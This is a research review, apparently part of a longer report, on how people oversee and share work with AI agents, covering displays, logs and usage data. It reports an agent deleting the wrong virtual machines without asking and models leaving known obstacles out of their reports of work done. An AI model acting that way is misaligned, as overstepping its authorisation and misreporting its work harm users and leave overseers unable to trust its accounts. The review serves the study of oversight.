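In the third study, the requirements and assumptions appeared below the trace, and selecting one took the reader to the passages and screenshots that supported it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found enough information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four finished jobs with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per job.

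The researchers report their results as effect sizes, which put differences in seconds, percentages and ratings on a common scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new design and 270.8 seconds with the ordinary trace. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, and the correction multiplies the result by about 0.97:

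g = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65

The minus sign means the new design took less time. The 41-second reduction is about two-thirds of the ordinary variation between judgements, which is a medium effect.

| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New design | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per job | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
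| Time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when the person missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Four of the five intervals include zero, so the new design may have made no real difference to those outcomes. The interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes zero, and it is based on 11 judgements with each design.

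The small gain in accuracy is less useful than it looks. The published averages work out to 13 of the 24 wrong answers found with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new design. The whole gain comes from two correct answers that people rejected when they had only the ordinary trace. The new design helped people find errors sooner, but they felt surer about the ones they missed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised participants' confidence. The researchers had placed the ticks by hand to match the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

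Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have evened out the results for the two designs and hidden a real benefit. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. The tasks were also web searches with one accepted answer, and nobody in these studies reviewed code.

### The inferred definition of done

A stated definition of done lets the user check whether the agent is trying to achieve what they want. The user only has to compare a few lines with their own wishes, and can do this before any code exists if the agent shows the definition with its plan. This item has the most direct experimental support of the four, because the specification in these studies is close to such a definition. One caution is that many participants in the third study relied heavily on the list of requirements.

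The definition is most useful when it separates what the user requested from what the agent added. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, describes the model as filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. But the model has to decide which gaps are routine. An agent that treats a timeout as an ordinary failed payment would fill that gap without asking, and the user would never know there had been a choice. A line such as "inferred: timeouts count as failed payments" lets the user overrule that choice.

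People may not know what they want until they see a result. In the first study, some participants added food to the order after seeing the menu, and one was satisfied with five of the six tuna recipes. Aquarium ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted different calculations. A definition written at the start can therefore go out of date, and some participants in the third study wanted to edit the requirements and have the agent act on the changes.

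The definition hides any condition that neither side has thought of. Kaufman and Murali's programmers could spot a missing condition by comparing an assertion with a written description, clause by clause. The payment job has no written description that forbids charging a customer twice, so the developer has to compare the agent's list with their own knowledge of payments.

### Files touched

A list of changed files shows a developer where the project changed. If the agent was supposed to add payment retries but also edited the login page, the developer can quickly see that. The list doesn't show what the changed code does, so a faulty retry loop and a sound one could produce exactly the same list. It also leaves out effects beyond the project, such as a sent email or a new column in a live database. Opening the changed lines gives more detail, but a reader can easily fail to notice that an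 identifier is missing.

A bare list also doesn't show how the changed parts fit together. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, tested a map that shows this. Their interface draws a project as a few modules, named for what they do and joined by labelled arrows. A module blinks while the agent reads or edits its files, and stays highlighted after a change until the developer's next request.

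Sixteen developers were randomly assigned to work with a coding agent through either chat alone or chat plus the map. They all did the same three tasks, each building on the last, and had 15 minutes per task. Every developer passed all the automated tests, so the test results couldn't distinguish the groups.

Afterwards, the developers answered questions about the features they had built. Median scores were low in both groups, at 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. Each group earned 44 points in total, but they had learned different things. The map group earned more points for knowing how parts of the program related to each other (37, against 27 for the chat group), while the chat group earned more for knowing exactly where the code was (17 against 7). An AI model scored the answers, and no person scored them independently.

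The groups differed most clearly in pace. The chat group's later tasks took a median of 4.5 minutes longer than their first, compared with 0.4 minutes for the map group. Chou and colleagues report the effect size as Cliff's delta, which pairs every map user with every chat user and subtracts the share of pairs in which the map user slowed down less from the share in which the map user slowed down more. It was −0.80, so the map user slowed down less in most pairs. The 95% confidence interval, −0.95 to −0.37, is wide but excludes zero. The comparison was exploratory, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

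Highlights on the map often failed to attract attention in this study. The agent's work led to 19 updates that marked affected modules, but developers looked into a marked module before their next request after only nine of those updates. All eight developers with the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. To check changes, one wanted to see the changed lines, and another wanted to write tests that the agent couldn't see. The study included no planted faults, so it can't show whether the map helps people catch faults.

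### Commands run

The record of commands shows what the agent did besides edit files and what it checked. Comparing the commands with the request can expose an action that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a case from a simulation of the model's use inside the company. A user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the agent couldn't find them, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and work on machine 6 may have been lost. The machine numbers in the commands would have revealed the mistake, but reading the record afterwards can't prevent the damage.

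Commands show little about their purpose or effect. A short command can start a script that does a hundred things, and a successful test run doesn't show what the tests left out, such as the lost confirmation on the payment job.

The experiments give little support for showing users every command. Magentic-UI's full trace overwhelmed people, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command shown in a prompt. Making the record easy to reach seems more promising. Only half the participants in the second Magentic-UI study ever used the text of the trace, but everyone did in the third, where the trace was inside the main interface and each requirement was linked to the relevant part of it. Similarly, a coding agent could link "the shop's tests pass" to the command that ran them, so that a developer who doubts the claim can open that one entry.

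### Stated uncertainty

A statement of uncertainty shows the reader what to check first. However, it leaves out the mistakes that the agent is sure about, and the reader may assume that any point it does not mention is safe.

The benefit of highlighting uncertainty in generated code can depend on which kind of uncertainty the interface shows. A language model writes code in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability, so an interface can easily highlight low-probability tokens. Chou and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues on code completion, in which a model suggests the next stretch of code. Highlighting the tokens that a programmer would probably need to edit led to faster and better-targeted edits, but highlighting tokens by the model's own probability did not. One likely reason is that a model can split probability between two equally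 good variable names while giving a high probability to code that handles timeouts incorrectly.

For agents, the closest evidence comes from how the specification marked information the agent hadn't found. One participant in the second study ranked the specification first for this reason, and felt that the flowchart and citations conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any." Participants also wanted to know whether the agent had failed to find something or had found evidence against it, so the final design had both a question mark and a cross. Yet people using that design were more confident when they missed errors. The study tested the whole design at once, so it can't show whether the question marks made people more careful while the ticks made them less careful.

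A good uncertainty display should make people rely less on the weak parts of the work without making them doubt the sound parts. This is a reason to prefer specific statements to general scores. If the display says "The tests cannot show whether a timed-out payment went through", the developer knows which fact is missing and can look it up in the payment processor's documentation, whereas "90% confident" gives them nothing to investigate. People would probably ignore warnings that appeared on every line, as they do routine permission prompts. These last points are design reasoning, because neither the code-completion experiment nor the Magentic-UI studies compared specific statements with general scores.

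### Is the agent's account true?

All these displays are less useful if the agent's account is wrong. In the one failed pizza order, the person had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the basket, and the person believed it, but the basket held only two.

An account can also mislead by omission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had met the problems they left out. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The company is still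 investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over a related problem. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in telling users which steps it had and hadn't taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Test results like these show that a newer and more capable model won't necessarily give a fuller report, but they don't measure how often an agent leaves out an obstacle in ordinary work.

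Suppose the agent on the payment job tries to reach the card processor's test server, fails to connect, and falls back on the shop's stand-in. It then reports that all tests pass. The report is true, but it leaves out the failed connection, which is why nobody has tried the code against a real processor. The command log would still contain the failed attempt.

The log is more dependable here because the model doesn't write it. The software around the agent records each command as it runs, its output, and any error. Version-control software finds the changed lines by comparing the files before and after. The model can't keep an item out of these records by not mentioning it. An agent with wide enough permissions might be able to alter them, so they should be stored where it can't write.

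Only the model can report what the agent took "finished" to mean and what it was unsure of, and the user has to treat those reports as claims. The software can record files and commands directly, but the user still has to interpret them. Even an accurate record can give the user false confidence if the test it describes was weak.

Some displays combine information from software with information from an AI model without showing which is which. Vibe-GUIDE's modules blink in response to real file operations, but a model decides which files belong to each module and writes the descriptions. A developer who sees that only the "payments" module changed is relying partly on how the model sorted the files. A good interface would label the source of each part.

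### One screen for the payment job

Suppose the agent has written the retry loop, again without the identifier, and the developer returns from another task. One screen could show all four items. The entries are invented for illustration.

| Part of the screen | What the developer reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of | Whether a payment that timed out went through. Assumed that it did not. No test covers this. | The model |
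| Done means | Requested: retry temporary payment failures. Inferred: at most three attempts; the shop's tests pass. | The model, with the test result from the test program |
| Files touched | The payments file and the payment tests. Open the changed lines. | Version control |
| Commands run | Connect to the processor's test server: failed. Run the shop's tests: all passed. | The command log |

The "Unsure of" row shows the double-charge risk most directly. It states which fact is missing, so a developer only has to infer that if the payment did go through, a retry would take the money again. The file list would look the same if the code were sound. The failed connection helps only someone who already wonders how the code would behave with a real processor.

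However, the most helpful row depends most on the agent. An agent that treats every timeout as a failed payment won't report any doubt about it. The developer's best chance of catching the mistake is then to notice that the "Done means" row doesn't include protection against paying twice. People don't easily notice what's missing, so it may help to ask, "Could all of this be true and the customer still be unhappy?"

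For each error that the agent plans to handle by retrying, the interface could also require it to fill in what may already have happened when the error appears, and how it knows.

| Error to retry | What may already have happened | How the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| The connection fails before the request is sent | Nothing | The processor never received the request |
| No reply arrives in time | The processor may have taken the money | No evidence either way |

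The same question would suit an agent that resends emails or repeats hotel bookings. The agent could still answer it wrongly, but the developer would at least see the answer on the screen and could challenge it.

The screen could also do harm. Suppose the agent adds "no customer pays twice" to the definition of done and gives it a green tick because it assumes a timed-out payment never went through. The third Magentic-UI study suggests that the developer might then miss the fault just as often and feel surer that nothing was wrong. A safer rule is to allow a tick only when it links to a record made by the software, in this case a passed test for a lost confirmation. Without such a test, the line should read "no evidence".

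Only some parts of this screen have experiments behind them, and none of those experiments used this task.

| Part of the design | Basis |
|---|---|
| Listing requirements and assumptions instead of steps | Tested: the most accurate of three summaries, though each had different jobs |
| Linking requirements to evidence, and marking what is unknown | Tested as part of one combined design: people found errors faster, but no more of them |
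| Showing where the project changed | Tested as a map: possible benefits for understanding and pace, with no test of catching faults |
| Showing the commands | A full trace, tested on web tasks, left many small errors unnoticed; a short list is design reasoning |
| Putting the uncertainty first | Design reasoning, close to one participant's suggestion to highlight unverified requirements |
| Separating requested from inferred conditions, and software records from model claims | Design reasoning |
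| Asking what may already have happened before a retry | Design reasoning |
| Allowing ticks only for software records | Design reasoning, prompted by the rise in misplaced confidence |

A team could test the whole screen by planting this fault. Half of the developers would review the retry loop with the screen and half with the ordinary trace, and the team would count how many in each group fixed the double charge. The team would also need to include correct versions of the code to count false alarms.

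## Experiments on working back and forth

Under blended control, a person can step in before an agent has finished a task, change something and hand the work back. Researchers have built several systems for this and tested whether sharing a task between a person and an agent works better than leaving it to either one alone. Their experiments also show where transfers of control go wrong.

### Three systems for sharing a task

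Magentic-UI, the browser agent from the trace experiments, lets its user help with the plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Magentic-UI* (2025), a lead agent called the Orchestrator divides the work among other agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. It treats the user as one more member of the team. A job goes like this:

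1. The user types a request. If it is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language.
2. The user edits the plan, asks for a new one or accepts it. The agents start carrying it out only after the user accepts.
3. As the work proceeds, the Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If the plan no longer works, it proposes another for the user to approve.
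4. The user can pause the work, type a correction, or click in the agent's browser, which gives the user control at once. The Orchestrator can also ask the user for help, but its instructions tell it to try the other agents first.

Permission prompts depend on whether an action can be undone. The developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always brings up a prompt, and scrolling never does. A click might add a pizza to a basket or pay for it, so a second model checks whether each click needs the user's permission.

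*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor in which scientists divide work with an AI agent before the work starts. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, chooses one of several plans that the agent proposes, and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. The agent might search for papers, for example, then stop so the researcher can pick out the important ones. The researcher can correct the result of any agent step, such as by deleting irrelevant papers, and the later steps then use the corrected result. If the researcher rewrites a step so that the rest of the plan no longer follows, Cocoa replaces the later steps.

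CowPilot, a browser extension by Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025), lets the user and the agent settle who does each step when it comes up. The agent highlights the button it is about to click and explains why, then clicks unless the user objects within five seconds. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

When the user takes over in CowPilot, the extension records what the user clicks and types. A language model removes the irrelevant clicks and rewrites the rest in the format of the agent's own actions. Once the user presses "resume", the agent reads the combined history and chooses the next step. The history doesn't include the reasons for the user's actions, so the agent has to infer them.

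### Does sharing beat working alone?

Ou and colleagues compared a person and an agent working together with each working alone. Three of the paper's authors acted as the users. The 27 tasks came from WebArena, a set of test websites that includes shops and forums. The agent ran on either GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, or a much smaller Llama model.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Steps by the person, per task | Steps by the agent, per task |
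|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 0 | 7.0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 0 |
| Person and GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Person and Llama | 81% | 4.2 | 4.8 |

With GPT-4o, the team did slightly better than the person alone, by less than two tasks in 27. The saving in steps is much clearer. With the weaker model, the person took fewer than half as many steps as when working alone, but the team completed fewer tasks. The step counts leave out the effort of watching and being ready to object to each suggestion. The system's designers were also unusually well prepared to notice when it went wrong.

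Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require searching the web, coding and reading files. A language model simulated the user. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% of the questions correctly by itself, 42.6% when the simulated user ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each question. People score about 92%, so the help closed only part of the gap.

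Some of the improvement may not have come from working together. When Magentic-UI reached no final answer, the simulated user gave one instead, which happened in 18% of tasks in the 51.9% run. The human-written plans also often contained the correct answer. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal it, but it still did in 6% of the tasks where Magentic-UI gave the final answer.

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) studied 99 real users over 150 sessions of planning trips, analysing tables of data or writing the literature review for a scientific paper. The person and the agent shared a workspace, and either could edit it or send a message at any time. Users preferred the joint result to an agent's solo result in 86% of comparisons for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews.

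The agent working alone had only the person's opening request, while the team could also use everything the person said or did later. Working together does help the agent learn what the person wants, but a few good questions at the start might have taught it much of this without any transfer of control. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so these figures don't show that the team did better than a person would alone.

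Feng and colleagues asked 16 researchers to use both Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface to the same agent. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with chat. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly, and the median for usefulness was 3.5 with both. With Cocoa, the researchers spent less of the session just reading the agent's output (34% against 54%) and more correcting it (15% against 3%).

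In the lab, most of these researchers gave every step to the agent, partly because they were curious what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and did more of the work themselves, such as reading papers closely and working out the main idea. A single-session study of a new tool may therefore underestimate how much of the work people want to do themselves.

Most of these tests used agents running on GPT-4o, which far more capable models have since replaced, so the scores for agents working alone are out of date. Rescuing an agent should help less as models improve, just as it helped less in the robot-arm experiments when the model was already good. But someone still has to tell even a better model the traveller's budget, so that reason for sharing the work should last longer.

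### Taking part can mislead people

Involving people more doesn't always improve the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined how taking part in an agent's planning and in its execution affected people's trust and the outcome. In the study, 248 people used an agent that first planned and then carried out six simulated everyday tasks of varying risk, including booking flights and making credit card payments.

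Taking part in the agent's work helped people repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes during execution. The agent worked well when it had a good plan and the person stepped in where necessary. In some tasks, though, people made the plan worse. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions.

It didn't make their trust more accurate either. He et al. suggest that a plausible plan can lead people to trust an agent that is wrong. The Magentic-UI users who accepted a wrong answer because its steps seemed logical made a similar mistake, although they were only looking at the agent's work. Editing a plan evidently doesn't prevent this mistake. On the payment job, a developer could reorder the steps and improve the wording without asking whether a timed-out payment might have gone through.

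He et al. conclude that how much users are involved should depend on the task and the user. One reasonable approach is to involve people where they know something the agent doesn't. Magentic-UI's test users often edited plans to add their own preferences, which an agent could not have supplied however well it planned.

### Who notices that the agent needs help?

A person can take over from an agent on their own initiative or at the agent's request. *ProSoftArena* (2026) compares these two arrangements. The benchmark has 436 tasks in 13 professional programs, but the comparison covers only the VS Code editor. In the first arrangement, an expert watched the agent, took over when it made a serious mistake, and then handed the task back. In the second, the agent could ask the expert to do something specific. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model.

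| Agent and type of task | Agent alone | Expert could take over | Agent could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic operations | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, longer tasks | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic operations | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, longer tasks | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% |

Expert takeovers helped greatly, but letting the agents ask for help made almost no difference because they rarely did. On the longer tasks with GPT-5, the expert took over 2.9 times per task, while GPT-5 asked for help only 0.3 times. Neither model asked for help on the basic operations, though GPT-5 failed 44% of them, possibly because it didn't realise it was failing.

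The percentages are consistent with 15 longer tasks and 18 basic ones. If so, GPT-5 completed one more task when it could ask for help and seven more with takeovers. The weaker model gained more from takeovers than GPT-5 did, which again suggests that rescuing agents matters less as they improve. Both models are outdated, and newer ones may ask more readily. Usage records can show how often they ask in ordinary work.

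Takeovers also took more of the expert's time than the table suggests. With GPT-5, the expert spent an average of 47.5 seconds operating the computer on each longer task, not counting time spent watching. People working alone needed an average of 83 seconds for tasks of this level across all 13 programs. An expert might therefore have finished some of the VS Code tasks just as quickly without the agent.

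The expert could also see the agent open the wrong menu or repeat a failed click, but a defect such as the double charge gives no visible sign.

### When to ask and when to help

Magentic-UI also rarely asked for help, doing so in only 4.3% of tasks with the stronger simulated user and 10% with the one that had a plan, although it got about half of the answers wrong in both runs. Its instructions discouraged interruptions. Mozannar and colleagues chose their wording by trying the system out, because they had no reliable signal of when to interrupt.

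In tests with 12 users, participants welcomed questions that let them say something new but disliked prompts that repeated a decision. Several wanted more questions when a request was vague, and one suggested that an agent recommending restaurants should ask about budget and diet. Two preferred to get several questions together. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a basket, and some disliked being asked to confirm a change they had just requested.

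None of these studies tested whether an agent would ask for a requirement left out of a coding request. For the payment job, it seems best for the agent to ask about timeouts before writing the retry loop, so that nobody has to undo code. But that is an inference from the effort corrections take and from people's reactions to web tasks.

Good help can be badly timed, but most experiments change the timing and content of help together. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out. The help came from a program that always finds the shortest solution, so its quality never varied.

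The researchers divided 66 people equally into three groups. The first group had no help. People in the second could press a button to have the program make a chosen number of moves. Before each puzzle, people in the third set a timer that gave the program control of the board when it ran out. For example, they could ask for five moves whenever they had been inactive for ten seconds. Everyone started each puzzle with a budget of $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the program made. They received their average remaining budget as a bonus.

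Both kinds of help reduced wasted moves, with no significant difference between them. Compared with people who had no help, neither group got significantly further through the puzzles, and the timer group had less money left. Even so, people with the timer viewed the AI more positively than people with the button. Satisfaction ratings alone are therefore a poor way to choose when an agent should step in.

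The timer group had also chosen the waiting time themselves, and the program never gave bad help. A coding agent would have to interpret a pause on its own. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent more of their time not typing when fixing a silent defect. An agent that treated every pause as a request for help could take over when the developer was close to finding the defect.

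### When both work at once

Most chat tools make the person and the agent take turns. Shao and colleagues tested whether this matters by building a version of Collaborative Gym with enforced turns. Professional travel planners and data analysts, 20 for each task, tried both versions with the same agent. In each group, 70% preferred to work without turns. Without them, average satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 out of 5 for travel planning and from 3.55 to 4.25 for data analysis. The travel plans hardly changed in quality, scoring 0.81 and 0.84 out of 1.

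Working without turns requires each side to keep up with the other, and the agents often didn't. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real users. Some agents worked for long periods without telling the user what they were doing, or finished without saying so. In 40% of sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by ignoring what the user had already said and asking again. Every one of these sessions still produced a result, because the users made sure of it. A high completion rate can therefore hide how much work users do to keep the agent on track.

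Son, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied people who edit a workspace while an agent is still changing it. They first gave ten professional designers an agent that worked in Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. The agent compared the whole canvas before and after each step without recording who had made each change, so it sometimes misread or reversed a designer's edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening.

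The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO, which tracks the user's changes separately from its own. It revises its plan only if the user's edits conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve professional designers used it for 255 requests and then explained their actions while watching recordings. They edited or reused the work while the agent was running in 34% of requests, gave it new instructions in 27% and stopped it in 7%. They also left it alone at least part of the time in 69%.

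What the designers expected from the agent depended on what they were doing. The payment examples here are invented.

| What the person does | What the agent should do | Example from the payment job |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the part the agent is working on, or changes one item as an example | Adopt the edit, and apply an example to similar items | The developer rewrites one error message in plainer words |
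| Copies unfinished work to develop it separately | Continue with the original and leave the copy alone | The developer copies the draft retry loop to try another approach |
| Completes a step the agent hasn't reached | Leave that part alone and remove it from the plan | The developer writes the test for a lost confirmation |

Designers tended to edit directly when they had nothing more pressing to do and it was easier to show the agent what they wanted than to explain it. They gave an instruction when they were busy with their own work but thought words would be enough. They left the agent alone when their own work mattered much more.

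The agent can easily misjudge how far an edit should extend. If the developer reduces the retry limit from five to three in the payments file, they may want the change only there or across the whole shop. A designer can see at once when an agent has applied a colour to too many buttons, but a wrong guess about a retry limit may go unnoticed. In code, it would be safer for the agent to ask whether the change applies everywhere.

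The designers stepped in because of poor work in 15% of requests and a misunderstanding in 11%. They also stepped in to see or use a result early (15%), refine details themselves (10%) or follow an idea that the unfinished work had given them (4%). This suggests that a more reliable agent would reduce interventions over poor work and misunderstandings, but designers would still step in for the other reasons. Son and colleagues did not compare CLEO with another way of working or measure the quality of the designs, so their study does not show that working this way produced better work.

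### When the user also has to act

Sometimes the agent can't finish the job alone because only the user can do some of the steps. For example, a phone company's support agent might be able to change a customer's account, while only the customer can restart the phone. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres and Dong (2025) built a set of telecom tasks in which the agent and a simulated customer each have their own tools. They also tested agents in a version without a user.

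Success rates fell significantly when the agents had to work with the customer. An agent may know the solution and still fail to explain it, put the steps in the right order or check that the customer has done them. Handing a step to the customer therefore requires a skill that tests of an agent working alone don't measure.

τ²-Bench also contains airline and retail tasks. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent passes one of these only if it has told the user everything essential and left the company's database in the correct state. Scores on the telecom tasks are a better guide to how well an agent works with a user who also has to act, because Barres and Dong designed those tasks for this purpose. They published their results in mid-2025, so the size of the drop may be different for current agents.

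### What must travel with a handback

These experiments suggest that an agent needs four things when a person returns a task. None of the studies removed them one at a time to measure how much each matters, so the list as a whole is an inference.

| What the agent needs | What can happen without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The current state of the work | The agent acts on an old version of a page or file | Inference, supported by the failures to keep track in Collaborative Gym |
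| The changes the person made, marked as theirs | The agent reverses them | Observed with the first Figma agent, but not in a controlled comparison |
| What remains to be done | The agent repeats a finished step or returns to an abandoned plan | Inference, supported by how designers expected CLEO to divide the work |
| What the agent may and may not do next | The agent treats the person's own actions as permission | Inference; untested in these studies |

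The software can record what the person did and what changed. CowPilot records the person's clicks, and a coding agent can compare files before and after a takeover. If the goal or the limits on what comes next have changed, the person has to tell the agent, because a list of edits shows neither the reason for them nor those limits. CowPilot's "resume" button works well when the person has only corrected a wrong click and the goal is the same, but a developer who has just discovered that customers could pay twice needs to tell the agent more.

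Limits on authority matter most when a takeover gives the agent more access. Suppose a user takes over the browser to log in to a supplier's website and then hands it back. The agent can now use the account, although the user may only have meant to let it check a price. A good handback might cover all four items in two sentences: "I've logged in and moved the delivery to Friday. Find a cheaper cable and put it in the basket, but don't order anything."

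A long conversation may also still contain a plan that the user abandoned an hour ago, which can mislead the model. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing the conversation as a map of separate pieces that the user can include or exclude. The AI can suggest how to reorganise the map, but the user must approve any changes. At a handback, a developer could exclude the discussion of the old retry loop so that the agent doesn't return to it.

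The developer would have to be careful not to drop a limit when excluding the old plan. A written permission rule avoids this risk, as it also does when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

### What simulated users cannot show

Several of these experiments used language models as simulated users because they are cheap and let researchers repeat the same test many times. Simulated users are useful for comparing two versions of an agent or finding common faults. In Collaborative Gym, the failure types that were common with simulated users were mostly common with real users too (rank correlation 0.80).

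The rates were less similar. Communication failures appeared in 80% of the simulated sessions and 65% of the real ones, while failures to account for the workspace's tools and limits appeared in 13% and 28%. With simulated users, teams also often ran out of steps before finishing. In travel planning, the GPT-4o agent delivered every plan with real users but only 74% with simulated ones. Real people persisted when the agent was confused, and the real sessions had different working conditions, so the simulation was a poor guide to how often a team would finish.

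Simulated users can also make an agent look better than it is. The simulated user in the Magentic-UI test answered whenever the agent asked, and in the more successful run it had a plan for every question. It never got tired of prompts or approved something without reading it. But it could step in only when the agent gave it a chance to. Mozannar and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower limit on the value of human help, but this holds only for people who pay attention and know what to do.

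A person who doesn't yet know what they want may be the hardest kind of user to simulate. Shao and colleagues gave each simulated user hidden information about the task in advance, so a good agent only had to draw it out. The designers who used CLEO, by contrast, discovered some of their preferences by watching the agent work. Similarly, a developer might realise that customers could pay twice only after seeing "timeout" in the agent's list of failures to retry. A simulated user whose instructions already mention double charges can't show how often developers would discover the problem this way.

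## Usage records from deployed agents

Unlike simulations and most experiments, usage records come from people doing their own work, sometimes millions of people. The software logs each message, approval and interruption, but not why a person pressed a key or whether they read the screen first. Researchers have to infer that, usually by having a language model read the session and label it. The companies that sell the agents hold most of the largest datasets, and outsiders can't check how the companies classified the data.

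### How long agents work between messages

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. It times each turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

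In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread of turn lengths in almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Among the Claude Code sessions, the median turn took about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Turn length is only a rough guide to an agent's independence, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

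An agent can take many actions in response to one message. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found around ten actions per user message and about four turns in a typical session. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, describes a similar pattern in 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026, where users wrote rarely and each message set off a long loop of model calls and tool use. The paper's totals work out to about 59 model calls per session.

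Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge whether the user or the agent made each one. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Unlike the number of actions, these percentages depend on a model's judgement, and the model can easily miss a decision that nobody mentions, such as treating a timeout as a failed charge. People may therefore make fewer of the decisions that matter than the 70% suggests.

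### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's autonomy study compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of oversight strategy. A newcomer who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who has turned the prompts off has to watch the work and stop it when something looks wrong. On the payment job, the newcomer would refuse an edit, while the experienced developer would let the agent write the retry loop and press Escape when they saw timeouts in it. If Anthropic is right, experienced users still oversee the agent, but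 have moved from agent-led work with approval towards blended control.

These two trends have other possible explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

The people with 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. A rate per turn also doesn't account for how many actions each turn contains. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as newcomers' turns, their nine interruptions per hundred turns would be slightly fewer per action than newcomers' five per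 hundred.

Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using logs alone. They would need to follow the same people over time on similar tasks and record what those people looked at, ideally planting a few mistakes to see whether people notice them.

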